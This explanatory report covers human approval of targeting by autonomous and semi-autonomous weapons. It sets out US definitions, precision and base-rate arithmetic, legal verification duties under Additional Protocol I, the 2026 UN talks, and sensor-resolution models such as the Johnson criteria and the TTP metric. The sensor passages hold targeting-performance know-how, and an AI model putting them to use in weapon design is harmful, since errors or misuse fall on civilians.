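# Data and sensing requirements for human-authorised autonomous weapons firing decisions

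## What a human-authorised firing decision is

Armed forces use software to search sensor data for possible targets, and with many of these systems a person must still approve the use of force. In a human-authorised firing decision, the software finds or proposes a target, someone with the authority to fire decides whether to approve the attack, and the weapon fires only within the limits of that approval. The approval can cover one specific target, such as a particular truck at a particular crossroads, or a category of targets, such as any rocket launcher inside a marked area during the next two hours.

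An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human authorisation and autonomy can overlap, because a commander may approve a category of targets and then send an autonomous weapon to find and attack them. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a targeting decision but does not itself apply force, such as a program that ranks suspected military vehicles on an analyst's screen.

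### The course of one decision

Suppose a military staff is using a drone camera to look for enemy trucks in a district. People first make choices such as which roads the camera covers and at what hours. They also give the software a target profile, which is the set of sensed features it uses to identify a target. For a truck, these might include its length and the shape of its cargo bed. A truck that stays outside the camera's view is excluded from the decision at this stage, and no later step adds it back.

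Detection separates an object from its background and establishes only that something is there. Recognition then labels the object, and the label may become more specific, from vehicle to truck to military truck. If the software mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, every later step uses the wrong object, even if those steps work correctly.

The system also has to convert part of an image into a position on the ground. The distance between the reported position and the real one is the target location error, and a large error can send a weapon aimed at a correctly labelled truck into the house next door. The staff or the software then checks the object and its position against stored records, including the positions of friendly forces, earlier intelligence reports and the no-strike list, which records protected places that may not be attacked, such as hospitals and schools. An out-of-date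 list is a particular hazard because if nobody has added a clinic that opened last month, the check returns no warning, just as it would for an empty field.

A candidate that passes these steps becomes a proposal. It might consist of an image, a label, a position and perhaps a confidence score, which is much less information than the software used to produce it. The person who authorises can approve, refuse or ask for another look. They have to weigh things the software may have no information about, including who else is near the truck, what destroying it would achieve, and whether the evidence satisfies the legal duty to verify the target.

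Weapon release follows approval, sometimes after a delay. During that delay the truck may drive off or a bus may stop beside it, so an approval that was sound when the officer gave it may no longer be sound. After the strike, someone has to assess what the weapon hit. This assessment can supply ground truth, meaning independently established knowledge of what an object was, but analysts who view the wreck through the same camera may only confirm the label they started with.

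Real decisions do not always follow this order. Tracking runs alongside several of the steps, and a doubtful proposal may go back for a second search. Machines can also carry out most of the steps. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines a category of "semi-autonomous" weapons. These may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, provided an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Under that definition, the approval can be the only human act between the start of the search and the explosion.

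### What the person approves

In the narrowest form of authorisation, a person approves one identified target. They must judge whether the object at a given location matches its description in the proposal, and all the relevant evidence concerns an existing object that somebody can observe again. The weapon may still operate with some autonomy after approval. The department classes "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to a target after launch, as semi-autonomous. It relies on the crew's tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that only the selected target is within the seeker's reach when the seeker switches on. If another vehicle has entered that area, the missile may lock on to the wrong one even though the approval was correct.

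A commander who approves a category of target within a set area and time gives consent before anyone has found a target. The commander must judge the description, the area, the time limit, and the reliability of the software that will match objects to the description, without an image to examine. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and attack enemy radar emitters by itself. The people who launched it approved attacks on radars as a class before the drone found a particular one.

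Under supervision with a power to stop, the system selects and engages targets unless the person watching halts it. Doing nothing therefore has the effect of an approval, so the person needs enough time to intervene as well as enough information. US policy accordingly requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This arrangement is usually justified by the need for speed. US policy exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are sudden or too numerous to handle one by one, but only if the targets are equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

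US doctrine may be moving towards supervision. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon approved a revision of the joint targeting manual in April 2026, and its chapter on the future of targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Because that chapter is about the future, it is weak evidence about what units do now. The manual describes a human initiating the action in current practice, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

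The form of authorisation depends on the rules for using a weapon as well as on its hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop" (supervising). Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must make the final call on each engagement. If that is right, a rule about use keeps the Altius in the narrowest form of authorisation, and changing that rule could move it into another form without any change to the aircraft.

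### The US definitions

Directive 3000.09 distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapon systems by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The term includes supervised weapons that an operator can override.

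The department uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An officer who approves an attack on six tanks on a certain ridge is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. An officer who approves an attack on any tank in the valley until noon, and leaves the weapon to find them, has also authorised force but is using an autonomous weapon.

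The boundary between an officer selecting a group of targets and a weapon searching for a type of target is not always clear. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, the officer's selection of a group has arguably become a search for a type, without anyone making a new decision.

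The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with supervised ones and "out of the loop" with full autonomy, and notes that US policy does not prohibit the last. Public statements can use "in the loop" more broadly. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is true only in the sense that the directive requires all these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service reads as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can meet that standard without seeing any individual target.

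Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones do not. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapon systems, so it appears to exclude a decision-support system that proposes targets for a separate gun or aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to close that gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. There is a good case for this, because an error in such software can affect every weapon it serves.

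The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and to review it every year, so that the policy, including its definitions, keeps pace with changes in AI. The deadline was in early September, but no update appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the review has concluded.

### Four rates and 1,000 vehicles

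Whatever a weapon is called, the person who authorises it depends on how often its target reports are right. An invented example shows how to calculate this. Software examines every vehicle in an area that holds 20 military trucks and 980 other vehicles. It correctly identifies 95% of the military trucks and wrongly reports 2% of the other vehicles as military trucks.

| | Reported as military trucks | Not reported | Total |
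|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| All vehicles | about 39 | about 961 | 1,000 |

The detection probability is the share of real targets that the system reports as targets, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. It covers recognition as well as detection, so a truck that the system detects but labels as a bus counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system reports as targets, here 2%. The base rate is the share of all objects in the area that are targets. Here it is 20 trucks among 1,000 vehicles, which is coincidentally also 2%.

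Precision is the share of the system's target reports that are correct. The software makes about 39 reports and 19 of them are right, so its precision is 49%. If *d* is the detection probability, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Many people find the result surprising because the software performs well on every other measure. It detects 95% of the trucks, mistakes only 2% of the other vehicles for trucks, and classifies about 98% of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But only 20 of the vehicles are trucks, so the software correctly identifies 19 trucks and wrongly flags about 20 of the 980 other vehicles.

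Precision therefore depends on the mix of vehicles in an area as well as on the software. If the same program, with the same two error rates, is used where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military trucks, it makes 475 correct reports and 10 false ones, so its precision is 98%. A commander cannot work out how many reports will be wrong in a given district from the manufacturer's detection probability and false-alarm rate alone. The commander also needs the base rate, which in wartime is often a guess.

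### What an approval adds

If this software sent its 39 reports, each with a label and a position, to an officer who approved them all, about 20 of the 39 strikes would hit vehicles that are not military trucks. A human would have authorised every one of those strikes, but the Department of Defense would still call them unintended engagements, its term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

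Greater caution alone does not make a strike more likely to be correct. Suppose the officer distrusts the software and approves only half of the reports, but has no way to tell which are correct. The approved half will contain, on average, nine or ten trucks and about ten other vehicles. This halves the number of both wrong and right strikes, but the chance that any given strike is correct remains 49%.

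Suppose the officer also has a second source, independent of the camera, which exposes 15 of the 20 false reports but leads the officer to discard one real truck. That leaves 18 trucks and 5 other vehicles, so precision rises to 78%. The improvement comes entirely from the added information, because the officer's training and good faith have not changed.

People can bring knowledge of their own to a firing decision. An officer may know that farm lorries fill the roads because the harvest is under way, or that an aid convoy is due at noon. Such knowledge can catch errors that no sensor would reveal, which is a good reason to involve a person. But the officer must have this information and enough time to apply it. Looking again at the image that misled the software is a much weaker check, because both may well mistake a farm lorry for a military truck when the outlines look alike in a blurred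 image.

An officer who approves a category never sees the 39 reports. Approving "military trucks in this area until noon" on these figures means accepting in advance that about half of the engagements will be wrong, and that proportion can worsen after the approval even if the software does not change. If ten of the trucks leave during the first hour, the software will report nine or ten of those that remain and the same 20 or so other vehicles, so only about a third of its reports will be right. The officer may have no sign that this has happened. A supervisor who can stop engagements could in principle catch the false reports one at a time, but needs the same distinguishing evidence as an officer who approves single targets, and needs it before the weapon arrives.

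## What has to be established before a weapon fires

An officer who approves a strike needs to know more than whether the software's label is probably right. The central legal rule, Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no civilian or special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. The rule also binds states that have not joined the treaty, because it is part of customary law, as Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). This rule and the related ones determine which facts someone has to establish.

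| Legal requirement | What someone has to find out | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a military objective | What it is or how the enemy is using it, and what advantage its destruction would bring | The enemy stops using it, or the fighting moves elsewhere |
| The person is open to attack | Whether they are a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are wounded, sick or surrendering | An injury, an act of surrender, or the end of a civilian's part in the fighting |
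| Expected civilian harm is not excessive | Who and what is in or near the target, what indirect harm would follow, and what the attack would achieve | People arrive or leave, or the target loses its military value |

### Objects, people and civilian harm

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank makes that contribution by its nature, wherever it is. A hotel does so only while troops are staying in it, and a civilian lorry only while it is carrying soldiers to the front. A camera image of the lorry's shape does not show who has requisitioned it.

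The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), uses this difference to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature. A weapon that searches for utility trucks taken over by soldiers, for example, could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, while one that searches for an enemy submarine's signature is much less likely to attack a merchant ship.

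Attacks on people require information that is even harder to get from a sensor. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but not if it is to help the other side. Signs of surrender are also ambiguous. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one getting ready to fire it.

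The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It acknowledges that human decision-makers also find these judgements complex. Its argument therefore relies on humans interpreting context better than autonomous weapons do, which is plausible, but the ICRC supports this with no measurements.

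Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The estimate of harm must include indirect effects that the attacker can reasonably foresee, even if they are distant or delayed. If a strike on a truck would also cut the power to a hospital, the harm to patients counts, but images of the truck will not show it. The military advantage depends on the wider plan. An attacker who destroys a radar as part of an assault on a whole air-defence system may take the whole assault into account, but must justify unrelated strikes one by one.

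The answers also go out of date. Attackers who learn that a target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. In the ICRC's view, this means collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals make clear that the duty to verify a target continues after it is put on an approved target list.

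### The limits of checking and the rule on doubt

Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, not to be certain of them. One draft would have made them "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, but Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the negotiators settled on feasibility. Precautions are feasible if they are practically possible in the circumstances, including the military circumstances. A commander may consider the danger to a reconnaissance crew, or other units' need for the same drone. The amount of checking the law requires therefore depends partly on the equipment available, and an army with a spare drone overhead will find it harder to justify not looking again.

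If an attacker still doubts whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to presume that they are. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them militarily. This wording fits doubt about how the enemy is using a known building better than doubt about what a blurred object is, which is the kind recognition software mostly produces. An attacker who cannot tell a farm lorry from a military truck must still do everything feasible to find out.

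Sari argues that software can apply the rule on doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. That would work only if the confidence figure is a good guide to how often the software is right.

### Four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts:

- **Information gathering** means collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
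- **Reliability assessment** means judging how far to trust that evidence.
- **Legal characterisation** means deciding whether the object belongs to a category that the law allows an attacker to strike.
- **Individuation** means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier work concerned.

Article 57 mentions only legal characterisation expressly. Sari infers the rest from the word "verify", the drafting history and military practice.

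Suppose a drone films a truck at an enemy depot. Analysts check that the footage is recent and that the truck is not a decoy. A commander, with legal advice, concludes that the truck is a military objective. By the time an aircraft arrives, three similar trucks are on the road outside. If the crew picks the wrong one, the strike may kill civilians even though everything in the target file is correct.

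NATO procedure spreads this work across several stages and offices. Analysts assemble a folder on the target and check its sources, and then reviewers at the validation stage consider whether an attack would be lawful. They all work from the folder's description of the target, and the attack may be weeks away. Only the last step, positive identification, checks that a particular object is the target described in the folder. When a target appears unexpectedly, a small team may complete all these steps in quick succession while continuously tracking the object.

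Sari considers individuation essential because the duty concerns particular objects rather than categories. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the object on the screen is one. He cites the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's judgment on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, in which the judges asked whether credible intelligence supported the classification of the specific target and found none.

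### Two weapons compared

Sari compares two configurations based on real weapons to show how people and machines might share this work. One is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars. It flies to an assigned area, circles, and compares any radar emissions with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures. If it finds a match, it dives at the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting.

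Before launch, the Harpy's operators complete the legal characterisation by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. They also choose the library of radar signals and set how closely a detected signal must match it. The drone then gathers some of the information, checks its reliability by comparing detected signals with the library, and picks out one emitter as the target.

Sari considers the machine's share of the work modest. The drone recognises the radar by its hostile emissions, the same feature that defines the category of target, so it has little to interpret. It also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track one object among several. But a radar signal contains no information about an apartment block next door, and if a neutral state operates the same model of radar nearby, the signature alone may not distinguish the two. The operators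 have to deal with both problems in advance, when they choose the area and the library of signatures.

The other configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a precision-guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael. Its software learns the features of a type of target and compares them with images from the weapon's sensor. In standard use, the operator assigns each weapon a particular target. Sari imagines a wider use, in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It would classify and rank the objects it finds, track its chosen target and confirm the match before striking.

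People would still choose the categories, approve the target profiles and set the required level of certainty. But the machine would now rely on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant facts. Tracks and a long barrel usually indicate a self-propelled gun, but a burnt-out wreck has them too, and destroying a wreck may bring no military advantage. The software would also have to follow the same object from detection to impact.

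If the software could revise its own target profiles or certainty levels after launch, it would be unclear whether it was applying a human's legal decision or making a new one. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and sees a heightened risk when machine learning changes the weapon's behaviour during an attack. Such a change would also require a new legal review of the weapon.

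### Whether verification can be complete at launch

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the duty to verify must be met. The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It argues that the law requires human judgement and that, by definition, no human selects the target after activation. In its view, users must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes, and it would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

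Sari replies that an operator cannot verify a specific object that nobody has found yet. If only humans may make the legal assessments, and only before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari argues instead that verification remains open until the weapon has identified the actual object, and that a machine may carry out part of the verification. He argues that the duty falls on people, but that nothing in Article 57 prevents them from using a machine to fulfil it.

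The ICRC can answer this objection better than Sari allows. A commander who knows that every vessel in a closed stretch of sea is an enemy warship knows this about each vessel, including any that nobody has spotted. The commander can therefore verify individual targets in advance by establishing a fact about everything in the area. This works only if the area contains nothing else that could trigger a strike, which explains why the ICRC's limits are so strict.

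Mixed traffic is much harder. The ICRC says that activating an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle would be an indiscriminate attack where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. In the earlier example, software with a false-alarm rate of 2% wrongly reported about 20 of 980 other vehicles as military trucks. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would still leave about one false report per mission. Reducing false reports to one in every hundred such missions would require a rate of about 0.001%. Keeping civilian vehicles out of the area may be easier than making the software accurate enough to meet a strict reading of the ICRC's test.

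The ICRC thinks that checking should continue after launch. The duty to cancel an unlawful attack still applies then, so the ICRC wants users to be able to monitor the weapon, intervene and switch it off. But it says a technical safeguard, such as automatic deactivation, is not enough by itself to satisfy the duty to take precautions.

Sari's view has the advantage of taking account of information that becomes available only after launch, but it depends on the machine's reliability, which somebody has to measure. He would allow a machine to do all four parts of verification if it can identify targets "above the threshold of doubt" and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Yet he thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold. A commander could set one for each mission, but would then need to know how the software performs in that mission's conditions.

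Leaving verification open also delays other legal judgements. Nobody can compare the civilian harm from a strike with its military advantage until there is a specific target. Sari describes three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon could send its sensor data back to a person, which would slow the attack.
- Software could make the comparison, although Sari doubts that current AI is sophisticated enough.
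- The weapon could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would limit its military usefulness. It would also need sensors able to detect that risk.

The two positions differ less in practice than in law. Sari says that, other things being equal, people must do the checking if they can feasibly do it with more confidence than the machine. The ICRC says that an attacker may have to choose a different weapon if that would allow a person to intervene and reduce civilian harm. Sari and the ICRC differ most when human checking would take so long that the attack would lose its value. Sari would then allow a sufficiently capable machine to proceed, whereas the ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take feasible precautions.

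Most of this dispute does not arise when an officer approves one identified truck, because there is already an object to verify. Distinguishing that truck from others and the duty to cancel the attack still matter until the weapon arrives.

### How certain is certain enough?

"Everything feasible" describes how much effort an attacker must make, but not how certain the attacker must be afterwards. A commander can do everything feasible and still know too little to attack. Sari compares the standards of certainty that states and other authorities use. The last column of the table applies them to the earlier example, in which 78% of the remaining reports were correct after a second source had removed most of the false ones.

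| Authority | Standard | Is 78% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Seek more information even if there is only slight doubt | No, more checking is needed |
| France, Spain and NATO's definition of positive identification | Reasonable certainty | Unclear |
| Norway | More likely than not to be a lawful target | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial | Unclear |
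| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation | Unclear |

None of these standards sets a numerical error rate. Norway's comes closest, because "more likely than not" implies a probability above 50%. But it applies to a single decision and was not written as a performance target for a machine. A system that only just met this standard every time would hit the wrong object in nearly half of its strikes. The ICRC commentary sets the strictest standard, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic because wartime intelligence is rarely complete.

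There are good practical reasons to set a number. Software that matches objects to a profile needs a cut-off, so somebody has to choose one even if the law does not set one. Without an official figure, that choice may fall to an engineer or an individual operator, and outsiders may never learn what it was. Testers also need a pass mark, because they cannot measure whether a system achieves "reasonable certainty" until the term has a testable definition.

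Sari argues against a fixed threshold because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. A ship's crew facing what looks like an incoming missile cannot safely wait for the evidence they would want before striking a parked truck. Precision also varies with the mix of objects in an area, so a figure from one test may be badly wrong elsewhere. Commanders might also come to treat a permitted error rate as an allowance for killing civilians. The ICRC adds that deciding whether a person is a combatant, or whether an object is a military objective, involves values and context that a formula cannot fully capture.

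These objections are strong against a number meant to decide whether a particular attack is lawful, but weaker against a maximum false-alarm rate that a system must meet under stated conditions before anyone may use it. Such a limit would set only a minimum level of performance and leave the legal judgement to the commander. NATO's target selection standards already do something similar by specifying how accurate and timely detection systems must be, including their target location error.

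### The UN talks in 2026

States have been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report containing a set of elements for a possible international instrument, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The definition may cover sensors and analytical software that only sometimes supply a weapon with data, and so could include some decision-support systems.

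The July draft of the report dealt with reliability in more detail. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- It prohibited the use of these weapons where users could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.
- It required testing in realistic and variable environments.
- It required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".
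- It required human judgement and control, and listed specific measures to put this into practice.

The final wording of these provisions may differ, since the experts revised the definition between June and September. The word "adequately" has the same problem as "reasonable certainty", because testers would still have to decide what level of performance is adequate.

The June draft said that human judgement and control did not require constant direct control, and that the appropriate level depended on the weapon and the circumstances. Several delegations thought this too vague. Sari agrees that human involvement should vary with context, but objects that the draft did not specify which parts of verification a machine may carry out.

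The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, a restriction that had appeared in earlier drafts. Together, these additions would have removed the need to answer the hardest factual questions before firing, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or who is using a civilian lorry. A weapon could still have mistaken a civilian object for a tank, and its users would still have had to estimate the harm to people nearby.

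Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A News reported that the conference did not agree to negotiate a legally binding treaty. The conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

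## What sensors can show and what they cannot

An attack on a truck is lawful only if the truck is a military objective, but a sensor can only measure physical quantities, such as how much light or heat reaches it from the truck. Everything else in a target report is inferred from those measurements. The quality of each inference depends on the sensor, the distance, the weather and whether the fact in question leaves any physical trace.

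### What each sensor measures

A daylight camera measures the light a scene reflects. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), a US Army report on how well soldiers can make out targets through an imager, attributes poor images to blur, noise and low contrast. Blur comes from the lens and from each detector element, which averages the light from a small patch of the scene. Noise matters most in poor light, when turning up the camera's gain can make a tank visible again but also makes the picture grainy. Contrast falls when the air scatters sunlight into the lens. Digital cameras also divide the scene into pixels, which can make a fence post look wider or narrower than it is, or remove it from the picture.

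A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it needs no outside light. A tank that has just been driven stands out from cool ground because its engine and road wheels are hot. Once the tank cools, the operator may have to raise the gain so far that noise obscures it. A hot tank is easy to find in an empty field but hard to find among other hot objects. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that such clutter can change the range at which an observer finds a target by a factor of four, and that very few features of a sensor's design have as large an effect. Thermal images are very difficult for untrained people to interpret.

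An imaging radar sends out radio waves and builds a picture from the strength and timing of the echoes. It works at night and through most cloud. The strength of an echo depends on an object's material, shape and angle to the radar, so the same truck can look quite different after it turns. Radar images also have a grainy pattern called speckle. Tall objects hide whatever lies in their radar shadow, and movement can smear an object or shift it to the wrong place in the picture.

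A signal receiver measures transmissions from other equipment, such as the frequency and pulse pattern of an air-defence radar, and transmits nothing itself. It can detect a transmitter hidden from cameras, but only while the transmitter is on. Hills and buildings can reflect the signal and make it seem to come from the wrong direction, and stronger signals can mask a weak one.

### Detecting, recognising and identifying

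In the Army's terms, an observer recognises a vehicle by placing it in the right class, such as tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier, and identifies it by naming the exact type. An observer who mistakes a Russian T-72 for an American Sheridan has recognised it correctly, because both are tanks, but has misidentified it. In a battle between the two armies, that mistake could lead a crew to fire on its own side or hold fire on an enemy.

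Detection is harder to define. Observers sometimes detect a target because it looks like one and sometimes because it is in a likely place. They usually scan a wide view, zoom in on anything suspicious and zoom out again if it is not a target. Even with a good imager and many targets, observers in the Army's search experiments typically changed the field of view three times before they found one. When an observer confirmed a target in the narrow view, the experimenters credited the detection to the wide view. Detection therefore appears to need very little detail, but Vollmerhausen and Jacobs warn that this low requirement comes with a high false-alarm rate.

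### The Johnson criteria

The best-known figures for how much detail each task needs come from Johnson, a US Army scientist who published them in 1958. He had observers look at scale models of military vehicles through image intensifiers, night-vision devices that amplify faint light. He also used charts of dark and light bars to find the finest pattern the observers could make out under the same conditions. He then worked out how many pairs of these bars, known as line pairs or cycles, would fit across the target's critical dimension, roughly the smaller of its visible height and width.

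The figures usually quoted for a 50% chance of success are 1 line pair for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs list somewhat different values, which vary with the background and the set of vehicles.

| Task | Line pairs usually quoted | Line pairs in Vollmerhausen and Jacobs | Pixel size for an object 2.5 m across, on the usual figures |
|---|---|---|---|
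| Detection | 1 | 0.75 to 1.7 | 125 cm |
| Recognition | 4 | 3 to 3.5 | 31 cm |
| Identification | 6.4 | 6.5 to 7.8 | 20 cm |

The last column allows two pixels for each line pair, one for the dark bar and one for the light. Identifying an object 2.5 m across therefore takes 12.8 pixels (6.4 line pairs × 2), each covering about 20 cm. Even with pixels that small, a trained observer would name the wrong type half the time. Two pixels per line pair is the minimum, and it assumes a sharp picture with good contrast. Haze, noise or a badly focused lens would make the observer more likely to be wrong, even at the same pixel size.

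The criteria are given to decimal places but are not that exact. A later researcher replaced the critical dimension with the square root of the target's visible area and revised the numbers to match. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found no details of how the standard figure of 6 for identification was derived, and had to assume that it came from a test with six vehicles.

### The Army's later model

Johnson's method scores a camera only by the finest bars that an observer can see through it. Two cameras with the same limit get the same score, even if one shows the faint, coarser features of a vehicle much more clearly. For this reason Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed". Their replacement, the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds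 what the observer needs at every level of detail:

TTP = ∫ √(*C* / *T*(*x*)) d*x*

*x* is the fineness of the detail, *C* is the target's contrast when its image reaches the camera, and *T*(*x*) is the lowest contrast the observer can see at that fineness through this camera and screen. The sum covers only the levels of detail at which *C* exceeds *T*. Because of the square root, extra contrast counts for less when the detail is already easy to see.

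The amount of detail that an observer can resolve on the target is then

*N* = TTP × √*A* / *R*,

where *A* is the target's visible area and *R* is its distance. Moving twice as far away halves *N*, even before the extra air between camera and target reduces the contrast.

The new numbers are not interchangeable with Johnson's. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* (Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen, 2004) equates one Johnson cycle with about 2.7 TTP cycles for recognition and identification. An Army requirement of 21 TTP cycles for identification may therefore be no stricter than an older requirement of about 8 Johnson cycles.

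Much of the evidence for the new metric comes from the people who developed it. They tested it with many combinations of blur, noise and contrast, and found that it predicted observers' scores better than Johnson's method. It did less well in a test at sea. *A target detection model predicting field observer performance in maritime scenes* (Culpepper and Wheaton, 2014) compared two versions with the results of field observers looking for small boats. One version overestimated how often the observers would detect a boat. The other had a correlation of 0.58 with their results. It used a figure for task difficulty from earlier publications, and the paper suggests that a figure measured for these boats might improve the match.

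### What doubling the resolution does

The TTP model converts resolved detail into a probability of success. If *V* is the amount of detail that gives a 50% chance, then

*P* = (*N*/*V*)^*E* / (1 + (*N*/*V*)^*E*), with *E* = 1.51 + 0.24 × (*N*/*V*).

When *N* equals *V*, *P* is 50%. If *N* doubles, *E* becomes 1.99, two to the power of 1.99 is about 4, and *P* is 4/5, or 80%. In the earlier example, cutting the pixels from 20 cm to 10 cm would raise the chance of a correct identification from 50% to about 80%, provided that the smaller pixels doubled the detail the observer could resolve. The camera would need four times as many pixels to cover the same ground, and the observer would still be wrong one time in five. Tripling the detail would raise the chance of a correct identification to about 92%.

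These probabilities leave out lucky guesses and careless mistakes. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that observers got about one answer in ten wrong even with perfectly clear images, whatever their training or apparent motivation. Including both effects lowers the 80% to about 74% for a test with 12 vehicles. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs do not know whether observers make such mistakes at the same rate in the field.

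Luck has a larger effect on tests with few possible answers. Someone who guesses between tank, truck and personnel carrier will be right a third of the time, so a score of 50% shows little skill. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate that removing the lucky guesses raises the requirement for this task from 3 line pairs to about 5.4. A camera built to the lower figure would perform much worse than its specification suggests.

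### The choice of alternatives

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that the range at which someone can identify a T-72 depends on what else the vehicle might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s, while Egypt, a US ally, owned both Russian T-62s and American M60s. A T-72 looks much more like a T-62 than like an M60, so telling friend from foe would have been harder if the Egyptians had brought their T-62s, even with the same camera and the same Iraqi tank.

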